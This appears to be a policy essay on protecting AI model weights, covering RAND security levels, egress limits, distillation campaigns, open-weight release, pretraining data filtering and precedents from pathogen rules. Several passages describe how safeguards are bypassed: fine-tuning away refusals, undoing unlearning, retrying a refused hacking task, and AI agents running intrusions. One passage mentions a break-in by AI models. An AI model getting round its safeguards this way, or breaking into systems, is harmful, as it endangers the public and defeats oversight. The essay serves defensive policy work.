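Suppose the theft of the chatbot company's best model would cost the company $5 billion and society as a whole $100 billion. A security measure would cut the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 3%. That two-point reduction is worth $100 million a year to the company (2% of $5 billion) and $2 billion a year to society (2% of $100 billion). If the measure costs $500 million a year, a company that considers only its own losses will turn it down, even though the benefit to society is four times the cost.

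These numbers are invented, and the $100 billion would be the hardest to estimate. But a company that counts only its own losses will spend too little on security whenever outsiders would bear a large share of the damage. The threat of lawsuits would push it to spend more, but victims would have to trace their injuries to the stolen model, and few companies could pay $100 billion. For a harmless model, the company may spend more than society needs, since a theft mostly moves money from one firm to another.

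*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) says that general frameworks such as the CSF leave each organization to decide how much security it needs. That is reasonable when an organization is mainly protecting its own finances, but companies can reach very different conclusions, and some companies' mistakes would harm the public.

The standard should therefore come from someone who takes outsiders' losses into account, which in practice means a government. It could specify which attackers a developer must be able to keep out, let the developer choose the measures, and have independent testers check the result. RAND has studied precedents in the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors, looking at how security rules are enforced there and what AI developers can learn from them.

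Governments have biases too. An agency that would be blamed for a theft but doesn't bear the harm from delays, such as a hospital getting a useful model a year late, may demand too much security. A government may also want the weights for its own intelligence work. RAND notes that companies will find it much harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services operate against domestic targets.

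### Duties that come with a hazard

The choice between the two reasons affects more than the budget.

| Question | Weights as property | Weights as hazardous material |
|---|---|---|
| Who may publish or sell them? | The owner decides | The owner must first show that the recipients can safely have them |
| How many copies may exist? | As many as are convenient | As few as the work requires |
| Who keeps the inventory? | The owner, if it wants one | The owner, for outsiders to inspect |
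| What happens to old versions? | The owner keeps or deletes them | The owner guards them or destroys them and keeps proof |
| Who vets the staff? | The employer, by its own rules | The employer, to a standard set outside the company |
| Who hears about a theft? | Whoever the owner chooses to tell | Anyone who could limit the harm |

The difference between guarding weights as a commercial asset and as hazardous material is clearest with old versions. A model loses much of its commercial value when a better one replaces it, but it can still explain just as much about toxic agents. A company protecting only commercial value might leave a three-year-old model on a backup server that nobody checks, because losing it would cost almost nothing. RAND lists extra, less secure copies among the ways a thief can reach the weights, and it treats gathering all copies onto a few monitored systems as a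 precondition for many other controls.

Vetting is harder to get right. Lisa Thiergart co-leads a task force that wants US laboratories to be able to defend against the most capable states. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) argued that US government clearances take too long for the AI industry and that laboratories depend on many foreign engineers they could not replace. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights. Some said the weights can't be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

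### EternalBlue

The US National Security Agency has already lost a dangerous digital asset, and the loss harmed others. EternalBlue, a hacking tool widely attributed to the agency, exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it online in April 2017.

A month later, attackers whom the US government linked to North Korea used EternalBlue in WannaCry, ransomware that spread between computers by itself. It infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, according to RAND, and British hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments. In June, NotPetya used the same exploit but destroyed data instead of holding it for ransom. RAND cites estimates that it cost more than $10 billion.

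The NSA lost a useful tool and some of its reputation. It did not have to pay the hospitals, so their losses would not have appeared in any budget for keeping the tool safe.

The case also shows why the owner should report a loss. The NSA reportedly warned Microsoft, which released a fix a month before the Shadow Brokers published the tool. Computers with the fix were safe from EternalBlue, although many organizations had not installed it by May. No similar update can stop a stolen model from working, but a prompt report would still help, because companies that sell DNA or run critical networks could watch for the kinds of attack the model makes easier.

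### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* is the starting point for most later work on this problem. For it, RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 *attack vectors*, or ways of getting at the weights. Some are familiar, such as guessing passwords and exploiting outdated software. Others include bribing employees, planting job candidates and armed break-ins. One requires only a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

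The experts estimated how likely each method would be to work against an ordinary technology company for five kinds of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. Eight methods were probably out of reach for everyone except state-level attackers. RAND then defined a security level for each kind of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
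| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access limited to what each job needs |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disloyal employees | Software that makes the weights hard to copy, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Most routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
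| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a fully isolated network, eight independent layers |

The levels rest on expert judgment, and the experts agreed much less about the higher levels than the lower ones. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND considered level 5 unachievable in 2024 and doubted that developers could reach it without help from national security agencies. *Securing AI Model Weights* also doesn't specify which models need which level, which is where the company and society would disagree.

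Level 3 has since become much more concrete. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls, adapted from a NIST catalog, that RAND expects a developer could put in place within six to 12 months. A first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which covers level 5, has also appeared.

Laboratories don't publish their security levels. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, with some well below that. On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Gupta, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*). Anne Neuberger,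 a former deputy national security adviser, thought the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

The newspaper relied on two unnamed people for the ratings, and Reuters could not verify its report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. But Faisal also reports that Anthropic had written in an August risk report that its safeguards weren't designed to stop state attackers who use previously unknown flaws, and that no frontier developer's were. Anthropic therefore disputes RAND's method more than the conclusion that a capable state could get in.

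Level 3 is roughly where a company might stop if it guarded its weights only as property. It would keep out criminals, rivals' spies and dishonest employees, who are the most likely to cost it money. Rosen said that going further would mean cutting systems off from outside networks and letting fewer employees in, which could slow the development of new models. Those drawbacks would fall on the company, while most of the benefit would go to other people. The companies may also need more time, since some measures at the higher levels take years to build.

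### Limits on outbound data

A hosted model's weights are enormous and its answers are small, so a developer can hinder theft by capping the rate at which data leaves the servers holding the weights, a measure called *egress limiting*.

Suppose the weights file is 2 terabytes and outgoing data is capped at 1 megabyte per second. A thief would need about 23 days to send out the whole file. Without the cap, a connection that carries 100 megabytes per second could send it in about five and a half hours. Customers might not notice the cap, since 1 megabyte is roughly 170,000 words of plain text, though a service that generates video would need a much higher one.

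The cap has to apply to all outgoing connections together. If each connection has its own limit of 1 megabyte per second, a thief who finds 100 of them can again copy the weights in five and a half hours. Compressing the file to a quarter of its size would also cut the 23 days to less than six. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines that risk and still counts upload limits among the most straightforward and effective defenses. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that Anthropic limits outbound data, and it recommends matching every outgoing message to an incoming request. An intruder then couldn't start a transfer from inside without also arranging for requests from outside.

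RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some called them extremely useful with almost no side effects, while others thought they would severely harm legitimate work and still fail to stop theft. A software-only cap is weak because an intruder who controls the server may be able to remove it, which is presumably why RAND wants hardware to enforce the limit at level 4. Even a good cap only delays theft, and a 23-day delay helps only if someone is watching the traffic.

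A cap on outbound data also doesn't stop an employee from walking out with a drive, and it doesn't protect secrets small enough to send quickly. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) covers the know-how behind the models, which can leak through a conversation or a conference talk. From 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, so a few months of stolen research can save a rival a lot of money. Some of these secrets are only a few lines of code, as Thiergart pointed out, and could be sent in a fraction of a second without exceeding the cap.

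### How far the comparison with dangerous materials goes

One way weights differ from plutonium or a dangerous virus is that a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. The rules for nuclear material rely on careful inventories, which can reveal that plutonium is missing. An inventory of weights would look complete after a theft, so the developer has to record who read the file and where data went. Even if a thief returns a stolen drive, nobody can prove that no other copies remain.

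Weights also have no *critical mass*, the minimum amount of nuclear material that can sustain a chain reaction. Someone who steals a few grams of plutonium is far from having a bomb and must steal repeatedly, which gives a government some chance of catching them. One complete copy of the weights is enough for any number of users. A fragment of the file is close to useless, however, so a thief who needs 23 days to copy all of it can still fail on day 20.

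Unlike hazardous material, weights do nothing until someone runs them, which helps the defender. A 2-terabyte model needs specialized servers, so the man with the toxic agent could not run it on his laptop, but he could still use it if a criminal group ran the stolen model and sold access. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a frontier model cost less than half a cent per thousand *tokens*, the word fragments that models process, and that a thief might work out the model's design from the weights. The need for computing power is therefore a real obstacle for an individual but a small one for a government.

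Model weights resemble hazardous material in the way that matters most for setting a budget, because outsiders bear much of the loss. The comparison fails for inventory and recovery, which are central to guarding physical materials, so preventing the first copy matters even more for weights than for plutonium. The danger also depends on which other models are available, because guarding a file achieves little once anyone can download an equally capable model.

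### Distillation

A competitor can also acquire much of a model's ability without access to the weights by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. The copier often asks the stronger model to show its reasoning, and discards poor answers before training. The stronger model can also grade the copy's attempts, which gives the copier more training material. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

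A cap on outbound data doesn't stop distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If an average exchange ran to 1,000 words, at six bytes per word, the total would be about 96 gigabytes, or a twentieth of the 2-terabyte file, and all of it would leave as ordinary answers to customers. RAND includes distillation in its 38 attack vectors, even though the copier needs only a paid account.

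Anthropic published those figures in February 2026. That month, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. The much larger campaign linked to Alibaba followed between May and July.

In September the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names six companies, the three Anthropic had already named plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies judge that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. The companies shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and sent requests through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide a customer's location. If a provider blocked one route, their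 software switched to another. According to the agencies, Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

Some of the advisory's dates are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models it accuses DeepSeek of copying between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but they don't say so. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that China rejects the accusations. Critics also point out that American developers have been accused of training on other people's work without permission.

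Anthropic could not precisely measure how much the copying helped, though Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*.

Anthropic presents distillation as a hazard as well as a loss of property, arguing that the copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible, since a copier chooses what to collect and has little reason to collect refusals. But a copy can learn only from the original's outputs. Fable 5 sent most biology and chemistry questions to a weaker model, so Moonshot presumably learned little from it about making toxic agents. The agencies' lists of copied abilities include reasoning, legal work, customer service and software engineering, of which only general reasoning and software engineering seem likely to help with hacking. On this evidence,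 the documented cases look more like losses of property than releases of dangerous capabilities, though copying a model that answered weapons questions freely could release such capabilities.

Developers can look for possible copiers among accounts that run around the clock and new subscriptions that reach their maximum use almost at once. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists these signs along with the agencies' recommended responses, which include giving suspected copiers shallower reasoning or quietly moving them to a weaker model. Secrecy keeps copiers from noticing and switching accounts, but a legitimate user, such as a hospital contractor whose scripts run all night, might also match the pattern and get worse answers without knowing it. Fable 5, by contrast, notified its users when it passed them to another model.

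Detection fails if the copier never opens an account. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign companies have been buying logs of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts. It adds that many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so abilities copied through a subscription may end up in a file that anyone can download.

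## What protection is left once the weights are published?

Some developers publish their weights on purpose. The man with the toxic agent then no longer needs an account with the developer, because he can run the model himself or pay someone who hosts a copy. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, notes that release permanently ends a developer's ability to monitor users, control their access, improve safeguards as weaknesses appear and withdraw the model.

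The model's trained refusals come with the file, but anyone can remove them by *fine-tuning*, or training the model a little further on chosen examples. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier attempts to make such safeguards resist tampering and found that attackers could consistently undo them within several hundred training steps. Fine-tuning is sometimes unnecessary. When AISI tested V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the model occasionally refused a hacking task, and the researchers got past this by trying again a few times.

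The computing power needed to run a model remains an obstacle. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), far too many for a home computer. But this protection wears off as smaller models improve. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the best models from a year earlier or less.

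### Open models in real attacks

Hackers already use models of this kind. Charles Li, chief analyst at the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5, said that Chinese hackers favor DeepSeek because it is fairly powerful and has "very low cyber guardrails", according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. TeamT5 found that state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine work, though it couldn't always identify which model they used. The firm had recorded no incident involving Kimi K3, which it believed was too expensive for hackers to run.

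The security company CrowdStrike reported that a Chinese-linked espionage group it calls Vapor Panda used AI agents against more than 200 organizations in 11 days, starting on October 17, 2026. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group got into nine of them, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). The agents ran mostly on DeepSeek, and a human operator stepped in at decision points.

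One of the intrusions used about 1.4 billion tokens of input. In AISI's tests, 100 million tokens cost an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. At those rates the intrusion would have cost about $17 with DeepSeek and $1,190 with Claude, although the group may have used a different DeepSeek model and a different mix of tokens.

The campaign is weaker evidence about published weights than it first appears, because CrowdStrike's findings, as reported, don't establish whether Vapor Panda ran DeepSeek from downloaded weights or through a hosted service that could have cut the group off. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that ARTEX, the software that directed the agents, can also connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and NDTV describes other Chinese hackers using ChatGPT and Claude Code. These cases are better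 evidence that attackers look for weak safeguards than that they need the weights. ARTEX also shows how little recalling published code achieves, since its author withdrew it in October because of the misuse, but copies still circulate, including a commercial edition.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers measure the gap by finding the earliest closed model that performs about as well as a new open one and counting the months between their releases. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.AI released in June 2026, matched the four-month-old Claude Opus 4.6 on 70 short hacking tasks. On The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months old. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse on the network.

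| Measured by | Published | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking, models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking, two models from 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

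The general figures come from an index that combines many benchmarks. On that index, Epoch AI put the average gap since January 2026 at 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It is unclear from these figures whether open models are catching up, because Epoch AI and AISI use different hacking tests, and the general gap grew slightly while AISI's shrank. All of these estimates may also be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

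Tests of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, suggest that the newest closed models had moved further ahead in hacking. In an assessment that NIST published, K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps of The Last Ones, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. It also failed all 41 tasks that required running an attacker's code through flaws in a browser component, while the strongest models averaged 20 successes, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

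But the evaluators had switched off the American models' safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal who can't get past a closed model's safeguards or pass its vetting may therefore get more help from K3 than from the closed model.

### What the gap means for controls on closed models

If the developer of the strongest model limits its hacking abilities to vetted customers, the limit matters most until someone publishes a model that can do the same, which on these figures takes four to seven months. AISI describes that interval as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can strengthen their systems.

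Open models could take longer to catch up after an unusual jump in capability. AISI cautioned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's October figure is for Z.AI's GLM-5.3, whose weights were released in August. A gap of six to seven months would put its closed equivalent in January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

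Turning away a virologist, or storing a hospital's conversations for 30 days, is also easier to justify during the gap, when no open model can do what the closed one does. Once there is an open equivalent, the same rules inconvenience the virologist just as much but stop fewer attackers. The case for spending heavily to guard old weights weakens too. The controls keep some value, because a person like the subscriber may never look beyond the best-known chatbots, and because each new frontier model opens the gap again. AISI's figures cover only hacking, so they can't be used to estimate how soon an open model would match a closed one on toxic chemistry.

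### The case for publishing

Published weights let outsiders check a developer's claims. AISI says some kinds of safety research, including some of its own, need them. Anthropic's figures for Fable 5's classifiers are much harder for outsiders to test.

A hospital that doesn't want a chatbot company to store its patients' records can run an open model on its own servers. Nobody else can then change or withdraw that copy. Customers lost access to Fable 5 for nearly three weeks in June after the US government's order, but a hospital running its own copy of a model would not have been affected.

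Open models also give buyers a choice of suppliers. According to Hindustan Times' *China's Lead in Open-Source AI Jolts Washington and Silicon Valley*, the Singapore bank Oversea-Chinese Banking built about 30 internal tools on open models from several companies and can switch models when a better one appears. Yoon argued in *Why China is suddenly flooding the market with powerful AI models* (2025) that companies could no longer sell AI as an exclusive product if a free model were just as good. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, describes start-ups and research institutions around the world that rely on Chinese models as an alternative to Silicon Valley. For a security team in a country that OpenAI or Anthropic excludes from its trusted-access program, an open model may be the best one available.

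Defenders also benefit from published weights. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July break-in by OpenAI's models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated, because a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware crew can.

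Most of these benefits don't require a dangerous model. The Singapore bank uses its models to summarize documents, help write code and analyze market trends, and none of these tasks requires information about nerve agents. Defense is the exception, since a model that is good at finding flaws in a hospital's software is useful to both the hospital and its attackers.

### Marginal risk

Supporters of open release also argue that a new model adds little to what attackers already have. The *marginal risk* of publishing a model is the danger it adds beyond existing tools, including search engines, closed models and other open ones. As long as anyone can download GLM-5.2, a second company that publishes an equally capable model gives the hospital's intruders almost nothing new. Marginal risk is a sound way to judge a single release, and it explains why one developer's restraint may achieve little.

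A small increase in risk from each release is less reassuring over a series of releases. If ten models in a row each make attackers 10% more effective than the last one did, together they make attackers about 2.6 times as effective, even though every developer can truthfully say that its own model made little difference.

The result also depends on what counts as already available. Moonshot has said it aims not to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. This amounts to a marginal-risk test, but a weak one if the frontier includes closed models. Only vetted organizations can use Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards, so an open model that equaled it would not extend the frontier but would still give everyone else those abilities.

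An assessment can also go out of date. The laboratory trial that found no clear benefit to novices used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about the marginal risk of publishing a model from late 2026. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received the updates. Skilled people could already do this by hand, so the model mainly makes it faster and cheaper. A developer that finds it underestimated a closed model's risk can change the safeguards, but it cannot change them on copies of an open model that others have downloaded.

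### Leaving the capability out

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model can still protect against misuse after the weights are published, because it doesn't depend on controlling the user. If a model never learned how to make a toxic agent, removing its refusals won't give the user that knowledge.

Developers can try to limit a model's dangerous knowledge in two ways. They can filter text on the dangerous subject out of the training data before *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of documents. Or they can train the model on the unfiltered data and then try to suppress the unwanted knowledge, which researchers call *unlearning*.

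O'Brien and colleagues compared the two, using harmless biology as a stand-in for knowledge about weapons. They listed suspicious terms and ran a classifier on every document containing two or more of them to determine whether to discard it. This check used less than 1% as much computing power as training. A stricter filter skipped the classifier and discarded every such document, about 8% of the pretraining collection. They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without filtering.

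A model could score 46% on the standard set of multiple-choice questions by always picking the longest answer. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and also scored the models without showing them the options. When the options were hidden, the filtered models did no better than chance. They lost no noticeable ability in other subjects.

The unlearning method, *circuit breaking*, trains a model to scramble its internal processing of the unwanted subject. It did about as well as filtering until someone tampered with the model. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, not aimed at biology, quickly undid the unlearning, presumably because the knowledge was still in the weights. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the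 unlearned models withstood.

That attack took about 17 hours on two chips. This was much more computation than earlier researchers had tried, but it would be cheap for a government or a well-funded group. The attack used less than a tenth of a percent as much text as the models' original training. Filtering should therefore stop a casual user and make the attack harder for a determined one, who can keep trying because the published weights never expire.

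Filtered models can also use dangerous information that they are given. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues observe that a person who can find the text doesn't need the model to find it. The subscriber might still need help understanding it, since he was stuck on a mistake he couldn't see.

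Kimi K3 is about 400 times the size of these models, so it matters whether filtering works in larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026) found in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that it works better as models grow. They removed medical knowledge, again as a stand-in, by cutting individual tokens, which did less damage to knowledge of neighboring subjects than cutting whole documents. For their largest models, filtering slowed the learning of medicine by a factor of 7,000, measured in computing power. But those models had at most 1.8 billion weights, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), so the trend would have to hold at far larger sizes to apply to K3.

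Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added active suppression to filtering. Between ordinary training steps, which adjust the weights so that the model predicts text better, they adjusted the weights so that it predicted medical text worse. To bring a model of one billion weights up to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone.

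Some developers of specialized biology models already filter their training data. The training data for Evo 2, a genome model, excluded viruses that infect animals and plants, and the data for the open version of ESM3, a protein design model, excluded a large set of viral proteins. It is not yet known whether the results for language models carry over to these systems.

### Why hacking is harder to leave out

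A model can lose its knowledge of virology and still write good software, but hacking uses largely the same skills as programming. To find a flaw, a model has to read code closely and notice what happens when a program receives input its author didn't expect, which is also how it fixes bugs. A developer can delete collections of exploits from the training data, but deleting everything that teaches this kind of reading would ruin the model for programming, its main commercial use.

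Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026, gives some idea of how much filtering training data can reduce a dangerous capability. Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and from the practice tasks in its later training, while keeping general coding material. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the changes. The Indian Express notes that nobody has independently verified the results.

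The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but the filtered model still succeeded at four tasks in five and outperformed its predecessor. By contrast, O'Brien's biology models fell to chance. The tests are too different to compare directly, but we would expect this contrast if most of a model's hacking ability comes from its coding ability. Moonshot's scores don't show how much of the lost ability fine-tuning would restore.

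### Chinese developers in autumn 2026

Most of the leading open models come from China, and several of their developers have become more cautious. Ding and Anderson reported in November 2026 that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had weaker offensive abilities and stronger defensive ones. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it that month. Alibaba introduced the newest version of its flagship Qwen series without publishing the weights. Z.AI still published GLM-5.3 in August, but first reviewed its security and warned organizations about vulnerabilities in their systems.

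The changes at Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot followed a draft Chinese rule of October 16 that would ban exports of some AI hacking tools. Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026) stresses that the rule is only a proposal. The rule probably doesn't fully explain the changes. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro about a week after the draft appeared. Training data has to be filtered before training, so Moonshot must have decided to filter it before the draft appeared, and the rule could have influenced that decision only if the company knew about it in advance. Alibaba also has a commercial reason to keep its best model on its own servers, and it had done so before. Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, as available only through a programming interface.

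Withholding the weights keeps every control that publication would end, but gives up the benefits of open models. Removing cyber data keeps most of those benefits but gives up some protection. Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing the data was a good balance between cost and effectiveness but "not perfect".

Neither approach affects models that are already public. Anyone can still download the original K3, and Ding and Anderson do not include DeepSeek, whose models hackers prefer, among the companies they say have cut back.

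## What do the rules for pathogens, nuclear material and chemical weapons offer?

Companies have so far made most of the decisions about who may hold or use a dangerous model. By contrast, governments license the holders of materials such as anthrax bacteria and plutonium, inspect them and require them to report losses.

People looking for precedents for AI usually turn to three bodies of rules. US rules on dangerous pathogens start from a list, nuclear rules rely heavily on quantities, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, depends on what people intend to do with a chemical.

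### The select-agent rules

*Select agents* are the germs and toxins that the US government controls most tightly. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) oversees them together with a branch of the Department of Agriculture. eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins* gives the current regulations, which work as follows:

1. *Listing.* The government names the agents that it thinks could severely threaten public health. The main list has 36 entries, including smallpox virus, plague bacteria and ricin. A second list has eight that also threaten animals.
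2. *Registration.* A laboratory needs a certificate before it may possess, use or transfer any of them. The certificate covers one site, specific agents and specific activities, and lasts at most three years. One person at the site, the Responsible Official, answers for compliance.
3. *Background checks.* Nobody may have access to an agent without government approval, which follows a check by the Attorney General. "Access" includes being able to get hold of the agent, even if the person never works with it.
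4. *Transfers.* The government must authorize each transfer in advance, and the recipient must normally hold a certificate for the same agent.
5. *Records.* The laboratory keeps an inventory of its stored agents, recording who took each one out and when. It also logs every entry into the rooms where it keeps them.
6. *Reporting.* A laboratory that discovers a theft or loss must immediately tell the government and the police, even if it has already recovered the material.

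The regulations exempt small amounts of some toxins. A scientist may hold up to 1,000 milligrams of ricin, or 1 milligram of botulinum neurotoxin, without registering. Bacteria and viruses have no such exemption, presumably because anyone with a tiny live sample can grow more. Model weights are similar in that anyone with one copy can make more.

Thirteen of the 44 entries belong to *Tier 1*, the agents that pose the greatest risk of deliberate misuse. A laboratory that holds a Tier 1 agent must keep it behind at least three barriers and have an alarm system. Guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes, or the barriers must delay an intruder until they arrive. Anyone who works unescorted with smallpox virus needs a Top Secret clearance.

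The regulations also cover information security, which they define by confidentiality, integrity and availability, much as NIST does. That part applies to the computers that control the doors and store the records. For the agents themselves, the regulations use the terms theft, loss and release. A government could divide the rules for AI in the same way, applying the CSF to a developer's networks and separate rules to its dangerous models.

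### The anthrax letters

The strictest of these rules followed an attack that the FBI blamed on an authorized researcher. In September and October 2001, somebody mailed anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organizations. Twenty-two people fell ill, and five died.

The rules at the time came from a 1996 law. According to *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation*, Congress had passed it because people could obtain dangerous germs too easily, and it covered training and transfers between laboratories. After the letters, Congress restricted who could have access to the germs.

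Investigators traced the spores to a flask labeled RMR-1029 at the Army's infectious disease laboratory in Fort Detrick, Maryland. Bruce Ivins, a scientist there, had created and maintained its contents. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concludes that Ivins mailed the letters alone. He died of an overdose in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, so no court tested the evidence.

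At the FBI's request, the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, reviewed the bureau's scientific work. Its *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it, and judged that the Justice Department had overstated the link. The same mutations might have arisen independently in another laboratory's culture. The reviewers could not say how much skill the attacker needed, or whether the work took days or months. They did not assess the rest of the case, such as the hours Ivins spent in the laboratory before each mailing, and took no position on his guilt. The FBI replied on the Department of Justice website that the new science had been significant in solving the case.

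Ivins's role is in doubt, but there is less doubt that the spores descended from a laboratory's stock. They belonged to the Ames strain, which researchers isolated in Texas in 1981 and which has caused no other recorded natural outbreak.

The reviewers also found that the powder had not come straight from the flask. If the flask was the source, somebody had taken some of its contents and grown more, and a count of the laboratory's stock would have shown nothing missing. Likewise, if a thief copied a model's weights, a company counting its own copies would find none missing.

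A panel authorized by a federal judge later read Ivins's psychiatric records, which began two years before Fort Detrick hired him. According to Good Morning America, the panel concluded that evidence of disqualifying behavior was "readily available in the medical record" if anyone had looked. The panel had the benefit of hindsight, and CBS News reported that its chairman had consulted for the FBI on the investigation.

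The government had started to change the rules before that panel reported. The White House's *Executive Order 13486* (2009) called for "personnel assurance practices" at laboratories that hold these agents, and *Executive Order 13546* (2010) ordered health and agriculture officials to create Tier 1. According to the trade magazine Occupational Health & Safety (2011), an expert panel scored all 82 agents then on the lists against 20 criteria to decide which belonged in Tier 1. The Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2012) set out the new requirements.

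These rules added a *suitability assessment* for everyone with access to a Tier 1 agent. The Attorney General's check mainly covers facts such as a criminal conviction or suspected links to terrorism. In the suitability assessment, the laboratory itself judges whether a person is reliable, and it continues to do so for as long as the person has access. Staff must report problems that could affect their own or a colleague's fitness for the work, and the laboratory must brief them every year on insider threats.

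### Licensing the holders of weights

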